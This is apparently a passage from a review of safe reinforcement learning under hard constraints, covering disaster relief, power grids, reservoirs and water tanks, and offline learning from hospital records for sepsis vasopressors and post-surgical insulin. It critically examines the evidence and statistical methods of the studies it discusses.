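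*Routing algorithms as tools for integrating social distancing with emergency evacuation* (Tsai, Rastogi and Kitanidis, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to route emergency vehicles with a fixed capacity. Learning saved time, but much less than social distancing added. The savings disappeared as vehicle capacity approached the size of a household, presumably because a vehicle that holds one household has to return after each stop, which leaves no route to improve.

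### Why averages over simulated disasters are weak evidence

An ambulance service answers hundreds of calls a day, so the city experiences its average performance, but a county may face only one major hurricane in a generation. Suppose a policy serves every community in time in 950 of 1,000 simulated storms, and leaves one community without water for four days in the other 50. Its average could be excellent, but if the real storm resembles one of those 50, the policy's success in the other 950 simulations doesn't help that community.

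The estimate of 5% also depends on how the designer generated the storms. Jin had no realistic series of demand data and used random processes, two of which are common models of share prices. In the main setting, demand at each place started between 1,200 and 2,000 kits and could not exceed 2,000, which rules out the sudden large surge that a disaster can bring. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on five patterns of disruption, such as early recovery or a delayed peak. They tested on Hurricane Ian, which was a useful check for distribution shift. But they estimated need from power cuts and applications for federal aid, and took normal supply levels from the records of a food bank network, so the test does not reproduce the relief that people received.

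The 20 runs of this test used different random variations in demand, supply and transport, but all followed the same storm. The statistical tests can show that MAPPO's advantage did not come from those variations, but not how MAPPO would perform in a different hurricane.

Hard limits have the same problem when they depend on an accurate road map. Tonwe lists bridge failures and sudden road closures among the main ways the dispatch program could fail.

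Robust optimisation plans for the worst case within a defined set of possibilities, rather than for the average. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning*, describe models of this kind that allow for uncertain demand, facility capacity and road links. The plan must work for every possibility in the set, including combinations that may be very unlikely, so it can be expensive.

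None of these learned policies appears to have directed a real relief operation. Tonwe proposes starting with a trial in "shadow mode", in which the program would make recommendations in a live dispatch centre for comparison with human experts. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest testing their policies on records of past relief operations.

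## Tests on simulated supply, power and water systems

### Limits written as if-then rules

Some limits on allocating supplies should apply only in certain circumstances. For example, districts with low demand might get generous supplies only if districts with high demand have enough. In *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such a rule a situational constraint and train policies to follow it with a method named SCRL. An if-then rule is satisfied if its "if" part is false or its "then" part is true, so SCRL treats it as a choice between two ordinary limits.

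One test simulates the delivery of medical supplies in a Beijing district during the COVID-19 pandemic. A vehicle hands out supplies at a constant rate as it moves, so the amount a region gets depends on how long the vehicle stays there. If the two low-demand regions together get more than 800 units, the three high-demand regions must get at least 1,200. In the other test, a drone sprays pesticide on farmland in Saskatchewan, Canada. If one region gets more than 300 units, another must get at least 800. In both tests, the reward is higher when the policy uses less of the supplies or pesticide.

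The medical rule permits a policy that gives the low-demand regions 800 units and the high-demand regions nothing. The limits also apply to expected amounts, which work poorly for if-then rules. Suppose the high-demand regions never get anything, while the low-demand regions get 1,600 units in half of all runs and nothing in the other half. The low-demand average is 800, so the policy passes, although half of its runs break the rule. A policy can also fail even if every run obeys the rule. This happens if the low-demand regions get 800 units and the high-demand regions get none in half the runs, and they get 1,600 and 1,200 in the other half. The averages are then 1,200 and 600, which break the rule.

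For an ordinary limit $\sum_i a_i\rho_i\le b$, where $\rho_i$ is the expected amount for region $i$, SCRL adjusts a penalty factor $\kappa$ after each batch of runs, using the same update as a Lagrangian method. It subtracts $\kappa a_i/\sum_j|a_j|$ from the reward for each step in region $i$. For example, if region 1 must not get more than region 2, a step in region 1 lowers the reward by $\kappa/2$ and a step in region 2 raises it by $\kappa/2$.

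When a rule can be satisfied by meeting either of two limits, SCRL picks one at random to penalise, with probabilities inversely proportional to the penalty factors. It applies no penalty once either factor is zero. Always applying only the smaller penalty could steer training towards a limit that looks close but that no policy can meet. With factors of 2 and 8, SCRL picks the first limit 80% of the time and the second 20%. The two limits therefore contribute equally to the penalty on average, since $0.8\times 2$ and $0.2\times 8$ are both 1.6, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues say the method prioritises the limit that is closer to being met.

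The tests also include "priority" tasks, which require equal shares only if certain regions cannot get a minimum amount, and "joint" tasks, which require both equal shares and minimum amounts. The table shows how much, not how often, the allocations broke these rules, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | DDPG | RCPO | CAL | DCRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, if-then | 4.84 | 5.07 | 16.84 | 0 | 0 |
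| Medical, priority | 30.16 | 33.36 | 13.31 | 7.95 | 0 |
| Medical, joint | 54.04 | 54.04 | 36.18 | 41.03 | 37.17 |
| Farm, if-then | 4.85 | 11.49 | 6.71 | 3.52 | 0.01 |
| Farm, priority | 10.37 | 1.26 | 7.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Farm, joint | 19.54 | 13.22 | 18.61 | 20.30 | 4.31 |

DDPG ignores the limits. RCPO and CAL learn a penalty weight, but they cannot handle regional totals directly and use a substitute cost instead, which favors SCRL in the comparison. DCRL limits regional totals but can enforce only one half of an if-then rule. For the if-then and priority tasks, the table therefore gives the better result from two versions of DCRL.

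SCRL still violates the constraints in both joint tasks and, very slightly, in one farm task. On the medical joint task, CAL comes slightly closer to satisfying them. The constraints in that task are compatible, since amounts of 100, 300, 200, 200 and 0 for the five regions would satisfy them all, but the vehicle may be unable to achieve these amounts because it has to travel across the map.

Meeting the constraints lowers reward by varying amounts. On the farm if-then task, SCRL's reward was −45.4, compared with −2.1 for DDPG. On the farm priority task, SCRL and one version of DCRL both had no violations, but SCRL's reward was −9.5 and DCRL's was −31.3. The evidence for choosing limits at random is weaker. A version that always used the smaller penalty averaged 0.7 and 0.3 violations where SCRL had none, and one bad run in ten could explain either average.

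If the vehicle could stop unloading, a mask could enforce the medical if-then rule in every run. It would block deliveries to the low-demand regions once they had 800 units, until the high-demand regions had 1,200.

### Limits checked only at chosen points

Some limits apply at every point in an area, and no program can check infinitely many points one by one. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses sewage discharge as an example. Only one outfall operates at a time, and the policy decides when to switch to a neighbouring one. Each switch has a cost, and expected pollution must stay within a limit at every point in the area. The extended version, *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2023), sets the pollution at distance $d$ from an outfall to $1/(1+d^2)$.

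Suppose a beach is one unit long, with a checkpoint at each end and the active outfall in the middle. Pollution is $1/(1+0.5^2)=0.8$ at both ends and 1 in the middle. If the limit is 0.8 everywhere, both checks pass, although the middle is 25% over. Setting a stricter limit at the checkpoints can prevent this. Pollution changes by at most 0.65 per unit of distance, and with a checkpoint every 0.1 units, no point is more than 0.05 from one, so a margin of 0.033 is enough.

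Zhang, Yang and colleagues use an algorithm that adds checkpoints as it runs. It finds the best policy for a few checkpoints, looks for the point where that policy exceeds the limit most, adds that point and solves the problem again. With nine checkpoints, it produced a much better policy than a fixed grid of nine, which left violations between its points. In a ship-routing test in the extended version of the paper, even a fixed grid of 1,000 points produced a route that broke the pollution limit. Both examples limit only expected totals.

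### Voltage and line limits in power grids

A power grid has to keep voltages and the loads on its lines within limits at every moment. The equations that link power flows to voltages are well known, so a program can calculate the effect of an action before carrying it out. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) uses projection to replace a proposed action with one that satisfies

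$$h(s,a)=0\quad\text{and}\quad g(s,a)\le 0,$$

where $h$ covers the balance of power and the charging of batteries, and $g$ covers the limits on voltages, lines and batteries.

On a simple line, in units where the normal voltage is 1, the voltage at the far end is roughly 1 minus the line's resistance times the power drawn. With a resistance of 0.04 and a lower voltage limit of 0.95, the line can supply at most 1.25 units of power. If households use 1 unit and a policy would charge a battery at 0.5, the correction cuts the charging to 0.25 and the voltage is exactly 0.95. But if the resistance is really 0.05, the voltage falls to 0.9375, so errors in the equations or measurements behind the correction can let the voltage drop below the limit.

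The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports a similar error in practice, where a projection layer left a voltage violation of up to 0.0104, about 1% of the normal voltage. According to the review, this is acceptable in operation, but the layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback, such as an exact solver for the worst cases.

If projection repairs every mistake during training, the network never learns to avoid them. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* therefore phases projection out as training proceeds. This saves computing time in an emergency, but keeping the grid within its limits then depends entirely on how well the network was trained. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) instead keeps a permanent shield that checks each action by fast simulation.

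Some grid controllers enforce the limits less strictly. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) found that hard limits left the policy too little room to explore, so it adds the average voltage and overload violation to the operating cost. Because this is an average, one large violation can count the same as many harmless ones.

In the grid-storage task of *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems, all methods kept battery charge within its limits from the start of training. The policies had not yet learned anything, so the simulator itself probably enforced the limits.

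### Storage limits at a pumped-storage plant

*Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026) simulates a 100-megawatt plant that pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and generates power when electricity is expensive. The plant buys or sells each hour's power a day ahead, then adjusts its output every five minutes. It cannot run at very low power, and its maximum output can fall to 70% of its rating when water levels are unfavourable. The amount of water it has already used therefore affects whether it can deliver the power it has sold.

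A penalty for undeliverable offers works badly here. If the plant sells 20 MW but cannot run below 30 MW, it has to stand idle and buy the 20 MW back in the real-time market, at about the same price on average. The offer costs little and may even make a profit, so the penalty is almost the only thing that trains the policy to avoid it.

Park and colleagues combine three safeguards. A mask lets the policy choose only power levels that are possible at the current water level. Projection then simulates the whole hour in five-minute steps and reduces the offer if the changing water level would make it undeliverable. A fail-safe controller takes over for at least the last hour of the day to bring storage to the 25% target. Throughout the day, the plant may not generate when storage is below 5% or pump when it is above 95%.

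The tests covered 48 simulated days with three trained policies per method. The median undeliverable amount was zero with the safeguards, compared with about 6 megawatt-hours a day with a penalty instead. The safeguards also raised revenue from \$4,270 to \$7,583 a day. A plan made with perfect knowledge of future prices would have earned \$12,334. Removing the mask from the day-ahead offers left the median at zero but reduced revenue by \$747 a day, so the mask seems to help the policy learn rather than make the offers deliverable.

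Some offers could still have been undeliverable despite the median of zero. The projection allows a small shortfall each hour and skips the last hour of the day. Over the other 23 hours, the permitted shortfalls could add up to almost 10 megawatt-hours, more than the penalty method's median. Park and colleagues report that storage ended within half a percentage point of the target on 142 of 144 days, which leaves two larger misses, but they list three. They used synthetic electricity prices.

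### Loss of future feasibility

Correcting each action to satisfy only today's limits can leave no safe action tomorrow. Suppose a reservoir may hold at most 100 units of water and its gates can release at most 20 a day. It now holds 80 units, 20 will flow in today, and up to 40 may flow in tomorrow. A policy trained to store water proposes releasing nothing today. The level would rise to 100, which is within the limit, so the action is not corrected. If 40 units then arrive tomorrow, the level will reach 120 even with the gates fully open. Only releasing the full 20 units today is safe, because it keeps the level at 80 and leaves room for tomorrow's inflow.

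If a storm can bring $w$ units a day for $k$ days and the gates can release $r$, with $w>r$, the level beforehand must be at most

$$100-k(w-r).$$

For the one-day storm this gives a maximum level of 80, and for a three-day storm 40. Droughts instead require a minimum level. Suppose a town needs 10 units a day, the level must not fall below 10, and five days without rain are possible. The reservoir must then hold at least 60 units before the drought starts. No level satisfies both requirements, so no policy can guarantee protection from both the three-day storm and the drought.

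If a safe plan exists, a controller can find it by planning several steps ahead for the worst case. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach, without reinforcement learning, on a model of the water network in Randers, Denmark. The controller assumes that errors in the demand forecast stay within known bounds, and its plans specify how later pumping should respond to earlier errors. It kept to the limits better than both ordinary predictive control and a version with tightened limits.

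### Rooftop water tanks with a trusted controller

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, avoid such dead ends by keeping a return to a trusted controller possible. Their method, LAOC, pumps water into rooftop tanks of 80 cubic metres, preferably when electricity is cheap and clean. The tanks also supply fire protection, so they should stay near 40 cubic metres. The risk in each hour grows with the square of the distance from that level and with the square of the energy used. If $R_h$ is the total risk so far and $R_h^{\dagger}$ is what the trusted controller's total would have been with the same demand, LAOC must satisfy

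$$R_h\le(1+\lambda)R_h^{\dagger}$$

in every hour, for any demand.

Checking only this inequality can lead to a dead end. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and the trusted controller's total is 16, so that LAOC may reach 24 and has done so. Its tank now holds 35 cubic metres, while the trusted controller's would hold 40. If we ignore energy use, the trusted controller adds no risk in the next hour, so the limit stays at 24. LAOC adds $5^2=25$ whatever it does. The method therefore reserves part of the allowance:

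$$R_h+q_h\,(x_{h+1}-x_{h+1}^{\dagger})^2\le(1+\lambda)R_h^{\dagger},$$

where $x_{h+1}$ and $x_{h+1}^{\dagger}$ are the next water levels. Yang and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $q_h$, the trusted controller's action is always permitted in the next hour. The proof relies on a correct model of how pumping and demand change the water level.

The table shows results for 20 buildings over a year. The last column is from a separate test with random noise added to demand.

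| Controller | Mean energy cost | Mean carbon (kg) | Highest risk ratio | Highest risk ratio, noisy demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller | \$7,344 | 17,994 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| LAOC, $\lambda=0.4$ | \$6,872 | 17,037 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| LAOC, $\lambda=0.8$ | \$6,690 | 16,526 | 3.40 | 5.68 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | \$6,584 | 16,820 | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| Learned policy without limits | \$6,169 | 16,123 | 6.17 | 11.00 |

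LAOC never broke its limit, while constrained reinforcement learning often did, even though it trained with a stricter limit of $\lambda=0$, because that limit applied only to the average. Staying within the limit reduced LAOC's savings. With $\lambda=0.4$, its energy cost was 6% lower than the trusted controller's, compared with 16% lower for the policy without limits.

Yang and colleagues define the risk ratio relative to the trusted controller, which would make that controller's own ratio 1. The table gives it as 2.04, so it must use some other reference. The figures are still consistent with the guarantee, since LAOC's ratio of 2.76 is below the limit of $1.4\times 2.04\approx 2.86$. Noisy demand doubled the trusted controller's ratio and raised LAOC's to 4.36, still within the limit. Because the limit is relative, it loosens when the trusted controller does badly, and it sets no minimum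 water level.

### Flood limits and differences between the domains

None of these tests shows that a learned policy can respect a hard flood limit. The pumped-storage plant stops pumping when its reservoir is nearly full, but rivers keep flowing in, and its simulator discards any water above the maximum. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) includes a dam simulator that keeps each day's release within physical bounds but counts floods and shortages as weighted parts of the reward, so enough days of good supply can offset the penalty for a flood. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Reservoir Operation and Flood Risk Mitigation* (2025) also aims to balance flood risk, water supply and stable operation.

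Limits on handing out supplies, such as the call quota, are the easiest to enforce. Grid voltages react almost at once to changes in power, so a program with accurate equations can correct most actions one at a time, although battery charge carries over from one step to the next. Reservoir levels carry over for days or months and future inflow is uncertain, so even perfect equations for the dam are not enough. When no safe action is left, a grid operator can disconnect some customers to protect the rest, but a dam operator may have to let the excess water flow downstream.

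## Studies of hospital records

Hospital records contain real patients' responses to treatment, rather than responses calculated from a simulator's equations. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to learn a policy without trying anything on a patient, so any claim that the policy would have done better than the recorded treatment is based on an estimate.

### Learning and scoring a policy from records

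Researchers first divide each hospital stay into steps. A step consists of the patient's state $s$, the treatment $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Q-learning, a common method, then adjusts its estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward until they roughly satisfy

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

for the recorded steps. The learned policy picks the treatment with the highest estimate.

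Off-policy evaluation then estimates how that policy would have performed. One method, fitted Q-evaluation, repeats the calculation with the new policy's choices in place of the maximum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\approx r+\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a').$$

The policy's score is the average of these estimates over the patients' starting states.

Weighted importance sampling relies instead on patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. If clinicians gave treatment $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(a\mid s)$, and patient $i$ had a total reward of $G_i$, the estimate is

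$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If a policy always picks one treatment each hour, and clinicians pick the same one 80% of the time, they agree for a whole day with probability $0.8^{24}$, or about 0.5%. Of 10,000 recorded patients, about 47 count towards the estimate and the rest get a weight of zero. If the policy prefers a dose that clinicians give only 10% of the time, just 10 patients' records match it for three decisions in a row.

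Fitted Q-evaluation uses data from every patient, but its estimates for treatments that clinicians rarely tried are guesses. A policy that chooses the treatments with the highest estimates tends to choose ones whose estimates are too high. For example, if ten doses are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest estimate is on average about 1.5 points too high.

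Confounding, in which some factor affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, is a separate problem that more patients do not solve. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied patients with septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Some received only norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, while others also received vasopressin within three hours. In-hospital mortality was 38.1% with norepinephrine alone and 53.8% with vasopressin added. But the patients who got vasopressin were sicker from the start, with a median norepinephrine dose of 0.38 µg/kg/min compared with 0.15. After adjustment for 24 recorded characteristics, the estimated difference in hospital deaths within 14 days was only 1.6 percentage points.

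A program trained on the raw figures would treat vasopressin as a cause of death. Adjustment helps only with recorded differences between patients. A doctor may start a drug because a patient looks sicker than expected from the measurements, and the database may not record that judgement.

### Hazardous doses and the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) is a policy learned from hospital records that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues checked it against four hazards they chose from expert opinion and the literature. In the table, blood pressure is mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid. Both are in mmHg.

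| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Decision points with this condition | Share at which clinicians chose the hazardous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
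| Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 37% |

Clinicians made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, and the original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, an amount they found by trial and error. The retrained policy would have made a hazardous choice at 18,929 decision points, 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original policy.

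A penalty discourages hazardous doses but does not rule them out. Suppose survival earns 100 points and death loses 100. A 30-point penalty then equals 15 percentage points of survival, so the program still picks a hazardous dose whenever it estimates a larger gain from the records. If the records are sparse and confounded, some of those estimated gains will not be real.

A mask could have reduced the number to zero. All four hazards depend only on recorded measurements and the proposed dose, and a moderate fluid rate with no vasopressor avoids them all, so the program would always have a permitted treatment. This would not necessarily benefit patients. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps deliberately, and some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. A strict rule would need exceptions for such patients, and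 it would then depend on the hospital recording the reason for each exception.

The comparison also includes the policy's choices only in states that patients reached under their clinicians' treatment. If the policy guided treatment, patients would reach other states, where its rate of hazardous choices could be higher or lower.

Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy a value of 99.5, the retrained policy 90 and the clinicians 0. Festor and colleagues point out that the penalty itself lowers the retrained policy's value. The size of the advantage over clinicians is a bigger concern. If a survivor earns 100 points, as these figures suggest, a value of 99.5 would mean that hardly anyone dies, which no adjustment of fluids and vasopressors could achieve in sepsis.

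### Averaging records into time blocks

Doctors and nurses measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore often average the records over fixed blocks, and four hours is a standard length in work on sepsis. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined how this averaging affects the records of 12,238 intensive care patients given continuous insulin infusions. The records came from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III.

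Averaging can hide the values that a safety limit is meant to prevent. If a patient's glucose is 50 mg/dL at one o'clock and 150 at three, the block average is a healthy 100. The dangerous low is then missing from the program's training data, and a constraint applied to block averages would not rule it out. Frost and colleagues found that averaging masked many episodes of low and high glucose. It also merged separate insulin adjustments into one apparent decision.

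Grouping records into time blocks can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose reaches 250 at 12:10, and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 12:24. With four-hour blocks starting at noon, the recommended procedure pairs the insulin given between noon and four with the average glucose from the previous block, so that the program does not use information from the future. Because the high reading falls in the same block as the insulin increase, the program treats it as a result of that increase. The processed data show normal glucose, then more insulin, then high glucose, although the high glucose came before the extra insulin.

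To find out how common this was, Frost and colleagues identified 39,342 cases in which a nurse or doctor raised the insulin rate after a reading above 180 mg/dL, and 2,049 in which they lowered or stopped it after a reading below 70. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Even with one-hour blocks, more than 70% of the pairs of reading and response fell within a single block and so appeared in reverse order, and the share was higher with longer blocks. A calculation from the median delay gives a similar result, since two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same hour with probability $46/60$, or 77%, and within the same four-hour block with probability 94%.

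Researchers cannot measure how much this harms a policy from records alone, because nobody can run the policy on the recorded patients. Frost and colleagues therefore used the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. They trained a reasonably good but imperfect policy to stand in for a clinician, with random gaps of 10 minutes to 2 hours between decisions, and recorded its treatment of 18 virtual patients. They then trained three offline algorithms on four versions of this record. One version kept the original timing, another split every decision into 10-minute steps, and the other two used blocks of two and four hours. They trained each algorithm 50 separate times on each version and tested the results on six other virtual patients.

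Behavioural cloning (BC) imitates the recorded decisions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) are designed to improve on them while staying close to treatments that appear in the data. With the original timing, IQL and CQL clearly outperformed the policy that had produced the data. With four-hour blocks, all three algorithms did worse than that policy, and up to 60% worse than they did with the original timing. Among the resampled data, only the 10-minute steps led to any improvement over the recorded treatment, and that improvement was modest and occurred only with IQL. BC failed most dangerously, as nearly every run after training on blocks ended early because glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600.

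Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. For policies trained on blocks, fitted Q-evaluation on the same blocks predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. The evaluation was fitted to the same distorted sequence of events as the policy, so it reproduced the policy's errors. With the original timing, its predictions were fairly accurate.

Keeping the original timing requires only a small change to the method. If a decision lasts for a time $\Delta t$, the program adds up the rewards over that time and uses

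$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount for one unit of time. A dose that stays unchanged for two hours then counts as one two-hour decision.

The simulation probably exaggerates some of the harm. Its gaps between decisions were random, whereas clinicians return sooner to patients who are getting worse. The policies also had only a few measurements to work with. Frost and colleagues did not test algorithms that first learn a model of the patient. But the timing errors in real records do not depend on the simulator, and they affect much of the field. Of 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used resampled data. Three had tested their policies in a prospective human trial, two had tested them in a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

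### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study of this kind concerns only when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients at those hospitals and on 10,217 patients at 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. They divided the records into one-hour blocks. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose.

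In the outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37). In hours when clinicians' actions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule in the validation data as a whole, although the result for the 628 California patients was too uncertain to show a difference.

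Few patients received the whole treatment that the rule would have chosen. Clinicians and the rule both started vasopressin in 2,362 patients, but in the same hour for only 338. If these counts all come from the outside hospitals, they imply that both withheld the drug throughout for about 500 others. In that case, clinicians and the rule made the same vasopressin decisions from start to finish for roughly 850 of 10,217 patients, or 8%. The odds ratio can be calculated without complete agreement because it is based on hour-by-hour comparisons, but it relies more heavily on adjustment for differences between patients.

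Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result. For an outcome as common as death in septic shock, a standard approximation turns the odds ratio of 0.81 into a risk ratio of $\sqrt{0.81}=0.9$. With $R=1/0.9$, the "E-value" is

$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}\approx 1.46.$$

An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the whole effect if it were linked to both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46. A risk ratio of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt antibiotics, or surgery to remove the source of infection, could plausibly have effects of this size, and the study had no data on either.

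The result also depended on the researchers' choices. It was no longer significant with two-hour blocks, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. In *ABC'S of AI* (2026), Murray, Bauer and colleagues question the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so 21 reductions over a long stay can outweigh a death. They also consider the simple rules used for comparison too weak. One required a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 µg/kg/min, although 0.25 would have been closer to current guidelines.

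Murray and colleagues found the estimated benefit larger than expected, because a summary of randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs found that they reduced the risk of death by only about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah, quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautions that OVISS does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

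The 2026 analysis by Zhang and colleagues used two of the databases on which OVISS had tested its rule. Adding vasopressin within three hours had no clear effect on mortality, with a confidence interval from 7.8 percentage points lower to 5.5 higher. Adding epinephrine, another vasopressor, appeared to lower mortality by 9.7 points in MIMIC-IV. In the other database the estimate was 0.7 points higher, but that database had only 568 patients, so its estimates were very imprecise. The analysis compared drug strategies and did not test the OVISS rule, but it shows that an apparent benefit in one set of records may not appear in another.

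A randomised trial has since tested the simpler idea that giving vasopressin earlier saves lives. It covered 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that earlier treatment improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. Infosalus' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) attributes the study to Intermountain Health, a Salt Lake City hospital group.

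The trial appears to be Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR), which has the same sponsor, number of hospitals and question. According to the VASSPR *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025), hospitals switched every month between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until 0.4. A patient's assigned strategy therefore depended on the month they arrived, which removes the confounding that affects studies of records, although clinicians could still depart from the assigned strategy.

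Peltan and colleagues calculated that 2,050 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. A trial with nearly twice as many patients would probably have found a benefit of that size. For comparison, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower a mortality of 33% to about 28.5%. The trial did not test the OVISS rule, which chooses a starting point for each patient. Such a rule could help even if a lower threshold for everyone does not. But the result makes it harder to believe that the large benefit in the records came from starting vasopressin earlier.

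Studies of hospital records continue to find large apparent effects. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (2026), de Nadal examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. However, patients who never needed that much norepinephrine were counted as treated according to the protocol if they received no vasopressin. Judging by the reported figures, this applied to 63 of the 98 patients whose treatment followed the protocol, while 38 of the 57 others had reached the threshold without getting the drug. The comparison is therefore partly between milder and more severe shock. The association remained after adjustment for severity, but de Nadal does not claim that following the protocol caused the difference.

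### Insulin after heart surgery

Insulin dosing is better suited to learning from records, because glucose responds within hours and hospitals measure it often. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a policy trained to recommend hourly insulin doses during the first day after an operation. "Distributional" means the program estimates the whole range of possible future rewards for each dose instead of only the average. This could help it recognise a dose that usually works well but occasionally causes severely low glucose, although it does not by itself prevent the policy from recommending that dose.

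The researchers trained GLUCOSE on 5,228 patients and tested it on 920 others from the same database and 649 from a different one. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the following scores.

| Test patients | GLUCOSE | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same database | 0.00 | −1.29 | 1.29 |
| Different database | −0.63 | −1.02 | 0.39 |

The advantage shrank by 70% in the second database, possibly because Desman and colleagues had trained 200 models and selected the one that did best on the first group of test patients. The confidence intervals are narrow, so sampling error alone would explain only a small part of the fall. Selection could also have favoured a model that the evaluation method overrated, and the hospitals may have differed. Whatever the cause, the second database provides the fairer test. Hourly blocks may also have distorted the scores. Frost and colleagues found reversed events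 even in blocks that short, but they did not measure how hourly blocks affect a policy's score.

Patients whose clinicians gave doses similar to those GLUCOSE recommended spent the most time in range. The patients' condition could explain this result, even if the recommendations have no benefit. A stable patient with normal glucose needs little or no insulin, so the clinician's dose is likely to be close to the recommended one, and the patient is likely to stay in range whatever the program recommends.

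Desman and colleagues also tested GLUCOSE against expert judgement, which does not depend on off-policy evaluation. Two senior endocrinologists worked out doses for 20 patients using the whole record, including later glucose values. GLUCOSE, which used only the information available at each hour, came closer to their doses than the treating clinicians had. Its mean error was 0.90 units in the first database, compared with 1.97 for the clinicians, and 1.90 in the second, compared with 2.24. Two other specialists then rated the doses without knowing their source. They judged GLUCOSE's doses at least as safe, effective and acceptable as the clinicians' doses.

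These ratings are useful evidence that the doses are sensible, but they cannot establish how often the policy would cause low glucose. No patient received the proposed doses, and low glucose affected about 7.5% of patients under ordinary care, so a group of 20 would include only one or two such patients. The largest disagreements were at a glucose level of about 140 mg/dL, where GLUCOSE recommended a more cautious dose of less than 2 units and clinicians gave about 6 on average.

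### Treatments that lead to "medical dead-ends"

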